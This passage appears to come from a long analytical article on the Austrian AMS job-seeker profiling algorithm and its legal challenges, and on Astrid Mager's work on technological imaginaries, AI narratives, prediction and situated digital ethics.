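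Allhutter and colleagues answered that the model's version of reality depended on its designers' choices. The AMS could legally collect data on employers' hiring behaviour, but the model used none of it. Almost all the variables described the job seeker, which made unemployment look like a personal failing. Many of the categories were also crude. The model reduced health to a single yes-or-no question and sorted all occupations into "production" or "services". It treated women as one group, although employers in some sectors prefer them.

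They also objected that the model simply added up disadvantages. A 51-year-old woman with a migration background would get one deduction for each characteristic, but research on intersectionality suggests that such disadvantages can combine in ways a sum does not capture. This criticism is fair for age and gender but less convincing for migration background, because people with a migration background had their own models, in which the coefficients for age and gender could be different.

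Another concern was a feedback loop. If people in group C get less help, fewer of them will find work, and the next version of the model, trained on these results, will predict poor prospects for people like them. How serious this is depends on whether the programmes work. If the AMS was right that they hardly help people in group C, withdrawing them would do little damage. The AMS's own experience is not strong evidence for that, but the study has no data on the programmes' effects either.

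The best answer to the "harsh reality" defence is that even accurate predictions would not justify spending less on people who are likely to struggle to find work. Allhutter and colleagues note that Australia, Ireland and Sweden used similar predictions to identify people at high risk of long-term unemployment and give them extra support early. The AMS could have used its scores in the same way, and its decision to concentrate on group B instead was a political choice about efficiency.

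### Studying a system from its documents

The researchers could not run the models or watch advisers use them. They collected material from December 2017 to August 2019 and focused on eight documents, including two papers by Synthesis, a report by the Court of Auditors and the AMS's answers to questions from oversight bodies.

Comparing these documents showed how the official account changed. In 2017 the aim was to use a stagnant budget to help a growing number of job seekers. By February 2019 the ministry hoped to save money and staff. The company's first paper did not discuss how advisers would use the scores. After public criticism, its second paper called the algorithm a "second opinion". The first paper explained the thresholds as the result of a statistical optimization, but the AMS later said that it had chosen them so that misclassified people would tend to end up in group B, where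 people got the most support.

The documents were also enough to show that the published accuracy figures were less informative than they looked. The company reported precision of 80 to 84% for group A and 81 to 91% for group C. Precision is the share of people placed in a group who belong there, so it doesn't count people who belong in the group but were placed elsewhere. Allhutter and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which 30% of people belong in group A. If the system puts 30 out of 100 people in group A and is right about 24, it wrongly includes 6 and misses 6. If it puts only 10 in group A and is right about 8, it wrongly includes 2 and misses 22. Precision is 80% in both cases, but the system makes 12 errors in the first and 24 in the second.

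Documents are much less useful for finding out what would have happened to job seekers. The researchers could not tell whether the system made more mistakes about women or migrants, because the company had not published enough error rates. Nor could they tell how often advisers would overrule it. They expected advisers to have little time to do so, since the system was supposed to speed up counselling but also required them to explain the scores and justify any changes. In Poland, advisers had hardly ever changed the results of a similar system. This makes the concern reasonable, but the claim that existing disadvantages were "likely" to carry over into the Austrian system was still a prediction, and testing it would have required comparing the model's errors across groups and observing advisers at work.

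### The legal dispute

On 16 August 2020 the data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using the algorithm from 1 January 2021, the planned start of compulsory use, unless there was a suitable legal basis by then. It argued that profiling on this scale needed explicit permission in law. It also thought that the system might violate Article 22 of the GDPR, which generally prohibits basing decisions with serious effects on a person solely on automated processing. The AMS's internal rules left the final decision to advisers, but the authority did not consider these rules binding enough.

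The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban on 18 December 2020. In its view, Article 22 covered only decisions without any human involvement. Allhutter and colleagues had criticized this loophole earlier that year, arguing that calling the algorithm a "second opinion" allowed the AMS to avoid legal safeguards.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), partly closed it. Two weeks earlier, the European Court of Justice had ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use to decide on loans, and held that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if the bank's choice depends heavily on it. The Austrian judges applied this to the AMS. They found that existing law allowed the AMS to process the data, including health data, but apparently contained no provision permitting automated decisions. The case therefore depended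 on whether the score largely determined a job seeker's group, even if an adviser formally had the last word. The lower court had not established this, so it had to hear the case again.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled in favour of the AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), it found that advisers kept full authority and could use other information to overrule the algorithm. The trade site PPC Land reports that the judges also relied on the advisers' training and did not think they would simply accept the scores. Advisers had never had to use the system in everyday work across the country. Much like the researchers, the court therefore had rules and training as evidence of what the AMS intended, but could not tell from them what advisers would do when busy.

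Eurofound writes that the ruling supports the "continued use" of the algorithm. But *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, in The International, reports that the AMS had to delete all the system's data after the ban and that the project has ended permanently. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one. A new system would probably raise the same question about the advisers' role because, as Zußner (2026) points out in *Austria*, Austrian law still has no general definition of an automated decision.

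## The concept of imaginaries and Mager's views on AI

### From a Berlin workshop to a special issue

Mager studied data protection and search engine developers, and found that companies, programmers and newspapers had their own, often conflicting, ideas of the future. On 27 April 2018 she and Katzenbach held a one-day workshop in Berlin, "We are on a mission", on such ideas and their role in making and governing digital technology.

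In HIIG's *Book of Abstracts* (2018), Sally Wyatt of Maastricht University began her keynote with a story about a yoga teacher who asked the class to imagine being iPhones. She used it to ask how novels, films, metaphors and policy documents affect designers, politicians and users, and how imaginaries relate to the reality they describe. In the same volume, Klumbyte and Draude, two researchers from Kassel, drew on the sociologist Madeleine Akrich, who argued that designers build their own predictions about the world into a product, often without noticing. Imaginaries can enter a technology this way. For example, a designer who assumes that everyone has their own phone may build a login that doesn't work for a family sharing one.

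The special issue of *New Media & Society* that grew out of the workshop appeared in 2021. In its introduction, *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology*, Mager and Katzenbach (2021) kept the core of Jasanoff and Kim's definition, which rules out short-lived visions and the ideas of one political camp. But they rejected the idea of a single, linear vision that a state puts into practice, and described imaginaries as multiple, contested and commodified.

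### Multiple, contested and commodified

"Multiple" means that several imaginaries of the same technology exist at once, which can be true even among people who seem to be on the same side. At the workshop, Anita Chan of the University of Illinois presented fieldwork from two meetings of internet activists, the Chaos Computer Club's congress in Germany and the Internet Freedom Festival in Spain. Both had helped start debates about privacy, censorship and surveillance, but Chan found clearly different ideas at the two meetings about what makes people vulnerable to technology and what a user or a citizen is. She concluded that researchers should study such local data cultures and stop assuming that every place is moving towards a future designed in Western technology centres.

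People who dislike the dominant imaginary try to replace it. In the special issue, Becky Kazansky and Stefania Milan wrote about activists and technologists who do this. They interviewed practitioners and observed digital rights events, looking at secure computing, the Internet of Things and facial recognition. In their workshop paper, Niels ten Oever and Milan wrote about the internet's infrastructure, where engineers keep building new layers on old ones until the old ones are very hard to change. They wanted engineers to adopt an imaginary based on human rights, and academics to take part again in designing and maintaining the network.

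Mager uses the term counter-imaginary for a vision of a technology's future that opposes the dominant, usually corporate, one. Her main examples are the European search engine projects, whose developers both criticize Google and build something that shows how search could work differently.

"Commodified" means that companies make visions of the future part of their business. Joachim Haupt's article in the special issue, for instance, examines how Mark Zuckerberg presents Facebook in his public statements as a way to a better world. Such a vision can attract users, employees and investors long before anyone knows whether it will come true. Mager and Katzenbach conclude that technology companies use their rhetoric, technologies and business models to increasingly dominate how people imagine the future, and to take over part of public institutions' ability to govern it. For example, a ministry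 might adopt a company's description of a problem, then buy its software and end up depending on it.

### How much this changes the concept

In 2015, Jasanoff and Kim had already extended the concept of imaginaries beyond nation states, and Jasanoff accepted that several could coexist in a society, with courts, parliaments and the media favouring some over others. Calling imaginaries "multiple" and "contested" therefore mostly changes the emphasis. The claim about commodification, that the power to define the future is moving from public institutions to private ones, adds more.

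It can be hard to tell an imaginary from a mere vision. South Korean governments pursued their vision of nuclear power for decades. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to show its commitment to the "metaverse", a shared virtual world, but within a few years it had shifted its attention to AI. The metaverse had a huge budget and thousands of employees, which looks like institutional support, but it did not last, and few people outside the industry seem to have shared the vision. It was probably closer to a corporate vision than to an imaginary. Mager and Katzenbach's definition supports this conclusion, but doesn't specify how many people must share a vision or how long institutions must support it.

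Some counter-imaginaries are not imaginaries in the strict sense. YaCy's idea of a search engine run by its own users has lasted for many years, but only a small community holds it and no major institution supports it. The Open Web Index has a better claim because it received EU funding. It may be best to use "counter-imaginary" for an attempt to create an imaginary, which succeeds only if enough people and institutions take it up.

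### Criticism of the concept

Jessica Smith and Abraham Tidwell argued in *The everyday lives of energy transitions* (2016) that research on imaginaries of energy had concentrated on states and transnational organizations and neglected ordinary people. They found that residents of the uranium and coal regions of Colorado and Wyoming expected a good energy system to provide dignified, well-paid manual work. This imaginary remained "bounded", meaning that it mattered locally but did not spread to national politics. Mager and Katzenbach's emphasis on multiple and contested imaginaries only partly answers this criticism, because most people who use Google or apply for benefits belong neither to a technology company nor to an activist group.

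At the Berlin workshop, Christoph Ernst of the University of Bonn raised a criticism from media theory. He objected that STS scholars usually see the process as fairly linear, with science fiction and similar sources supplying possibilities that engineers then work towards. Following the philosopher Vilém Flusser, Ernst asked whether the media people use also affect what they can imagine. Someone who has only used search engines funded by advertising, for example, may find it hard to imagine any other kind. Ernst admitted that this comes close to radical scepticism, since researchers' own imaginations would be affected too. The theory of co-production already allows for influence in both directions, but a study that only collects visions from speeches and policy papers will still miss the influence of technology on what people imagine.

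It is also unclear whether imaginaries cause anything. Researchers typically find a vision and an outcome together, and something else may explain both. In European data protection, politicians' shared vision may have helped start the reform, but lobbying and national economic interests explain much of what followed. Evidence that the vision had its own effect could come from cases where people acted on it against their interests, or where governments with similar interests but different visions made different choices. Jasanoff and Kim's comparison of two countries with nuclear power comes closer to providing such evidence than a study of one company or one reform can.

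### AI as inevitable and as a cure

Mager and Katzenbach apply their argument to AI. Companies present it as inevitable and as a cure for social problems, governments adopt this story, and the companies gain power to govern as a result. If everyone agrees that AI is inevitable, politicians will mostly ask how to keep up, and they will seek advice from the firms that build it. If AI is also supposed to fix hate speech or overloaded public services, those firms get to decide what counts as a solution.

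Katzenbach and Jascha Bareis tested part of this in *Talking AI into Being* (2021), a study of national AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and highly disruptive to society, which fits the claim that governments repeat the story. But they wanted very different futures, which reflected each country's politics and economy, and they spent large sums pursuing them, so they were not simply copying the companies. The documents also cannot show where the story came from, because governments have their own reasons, such as military competition, to believe they must keep up.

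Language models can now write complex software and prove new mathematical theorems, neither of which they could do in 2020. People who dismissed the companies' predictions as hype were wrong about much of what AI would be able to do. This doesn't refute Mager and Katzenbach's main claim, which is about who decides how AI develops and what it is used for. Even with perfectly accurate scores, for instance, the AMS would have had to choose whom to help.

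The best argument that AI progress is inevitable is competition. A company or country that stops developing AI may only let others overtake it, so progress could continue even if nobody believed it was inevitable. Competition makes it hard for any single government to stop AI research, but it is a much weaker reason for a public office to adopt a particular system. Austria's data protection authority halted the AMS algorithm, and the project never resumed, although a court later ruled in favour of the employment service.

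AI progress probably strengthens Mager and Katzenbach's argument that technology companies "partly absorb" public institutions' ability to govern. The more useful AI becomes, the more governments depend on the few companies that can afford to build the best models. But the EU has adopted binding rules for AI since they wrote, so public institutions have kept some of that ability, and "partly" still seems about right.

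In *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?*, an article for the German news site n-tv, Stoppel (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are describing apocalyptic scenarios, and that critics suspect calculation rather than real concern. Hopes and fears about computers have long existed side by side. At the Berlin workshop, K. Weber of the technical university in Regensburg recalled that people in the 1970s hoped computers would revitalize democracy, while films showed them subjugating humanity. It is less usual that the companies promising a cure now spread fear as well. Their motives are hard to establish from outside, but the consequences can be observed. If the warnings lead to strict laws that limit the companies, the companies lose power to govern. If governments respond by letting the companies write the rules, Mager and Katzenbach's argument applies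 to fear as well as to hope.

### Prediction and the illusion of control

Mager's most detailed discussion of AI for a general audience is *Das Dilemma mit der Zukunft* (2023), a review of *Die KI sei mit euch* by Helga Nowotny, an Austrian STS scholar who has long worked on time and uncertainty. Nowotny's main argument is that predictive algorithms help to create the future they predict. They project data about the past forward, and people adjust their behaviour to the prediction, which makes it more likely to come true. She calls this a "self-fulfilling prophecy", a term she takes from the sociologist Robert Merton.

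Nowotny thinks such predictions are attractive because they make an uncertain world feel controllable. Even a bleak forecast can be reassuring. The danger is that people start to see the predicted future as the only possible one and stop thinking critically about it. She recommends using algorithms while remaining aware of their limits, and wants more "cathedral thinking", named after the medieval builders who worked on churches that would outlast them.

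Mager finds it convincing that algorithmic prediction is a new form of techno-utopianism, the belief that technology solves social problems. She explains that a score is based on correlations instead of causes, and is a probability calculated from groups, so it may have little to do with the individual. Her one reservation is that Nowotny calls for wisdom but leaves open whether this includes radical measures against the climate crisis, global inequality and capitalist exploitation.

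Mager also makes too strong a claim in the review when she writes that the AMS algorithm's sorting of job seekers led to discrimination against groups such as women and people with health problems. In their 2020 study, she, Allhutter and others had only called this likely.

Not all predictions fulfil themselves. Mager mentions the Covid pandemic, when governments relied heavily on computer models. A forecast of overcrowded hospitals could lead to restrictions that kept the hospitals from filling up, which would make the forecast wrong. Similarly, if an employment office gives extra help to people with poor job prospects and the help works, fewer of them will stay unemployed than the model predicted. Nowotny's mechanism therefore depends on what people do with a prediction, which is partly a political decision.

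Mager does not discuss in the review whether AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and she does not appear to have published a position on that question. Her criticism of technology companies does not imply one, since people who share it disagree about such risks.

### Shared values and local meanings

Mager's recent work on AI ethics comes from Academies for Global Innovation and Digital Ethics (AGIDE), a project the Austrian Academy of Sciences carried out with ten other academies around the world. According to the academy's *Project phases and publication*, the researchers began with interviews to find the main issues, similarities and differences. They planned up to three two-day workshops in 2023 to discuss the most promising topics.

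In *Narratives of digital ethics* (2024), Wendehorst, Eitenberger and colleagues, including Mager, found that core values such as justice, dignity and privacy were remarkably consistent across regions, as was their relative weight. They had expected people in different regions to emphasize different values. The regions differed instead in their narratives, the stories people repeatedly tell about digital technology, often with heroes, villains and a conflict. For example, privacy could appear in a story about citizens resisting a powerful state or in one about a state protecting citizens from foreign companies. Wendehorst and colleagues could not tell whether such narratives cause the differences in how countries use and regulate technology or are only a symptom of them.

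Five of the report's six main authors also worked on *Situated ethics*, a journal article published in March 2025. In it, Mager, Eitenberger and colleagues use examples from the same study to argue that supposedly universal principles such as privacy, accountability and transparency take on different meanings in different places. They call their approach "situated ethics" and want communities to help design AI systems and policies, so that companies and international bodies do not impose a ready-made ethics.

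The report stresses how similar values are, while the article stresses how different they are. The two are compatible if people everywhere care about privacy to a similar degree but mean different things by it. That would make the report's finding less impressive, though. If one person takes privacy to mean protection from the police and another takes it to mean protection from relatives who share a phone, an AI developer learns little from their agreement that it matters. Also, few people would say in an interview that they oppose dignity or justice. A better test would be to ask people in each region to judge the same concrete cases, such as whether a clinic may pass on a patient's data without asking.

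The interviews and workshops are well suited to finding out what people mean by a principle, but less suited to measuring how much weight whole regions give it, which would need large, comparable samples. National academies of sciences are also an unusual route to local perspectives. The people they can easily reach may have more in common with each other than with most people in their own countries, which could explain some of the consistency.

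Governments could also use situated ethics as an excuse, for example by defending mass surveillance as their own cultural understanding of safety. Mager and colleagues anticipate this and say that local approaches must stay committed to universal human rights, so that nobody can justify abuse of power or discrimination in the name of cultural values. This rules out the worst cases, but many others remain hard because human rights are also general principles that courts and governments interpret differently. Community participation doesn't settle these cases by itself, because a local majority can discriminate against a local minority.

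### A digital Europe from below

Mager makes a similar case for local initiative within Europe. The Austrian Academy of Sciences lists her 2025 chapter "Digital Europe from below", subtitled "Alternative routes to the Digital Decade", in *Project Europe*, a book on European digital innovation and policy. The Digital Decade is the EU's programme of digital targets for 2030, one of which is for three quarters of companies to use cloud computing, big data or AI. Under a target like this, adoption counts as a success in itself, whoever owns the technology and whatever companies use it for. This is a good example of a government accepting that AI is coming and mainly trying to keep up.

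A September 2026 portrait of Mager in scilog presents AI as raising new questions for education and democracy. In it, she said that the internet is not separate from the real world and that the power relations of capitalist society reappear there. Her view has changed little since her work on "algorithmic ideology", and she still proposes a public web index as the alternative. She called it absurd that people use a single tool for shopping, academic texts and investigative research.

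That is somewhat exaggerated, since many people already shop on Amazon and look for academic papers in specialized databases. But an AI chatbot that looks up current information needs an index just as a search engine does, so a public index could make it easier to compete in both fields. Whoever ran it would still have power over what people can find, since they would have to choose which pages to include and how to deal with spam and illegal content. A public body could also make these choices badly or under political pressure. The advantage of Mager's proposal is that citizens could hold such a body to account more easily than they can Google, if its rules are public and people can challenge its decisions.
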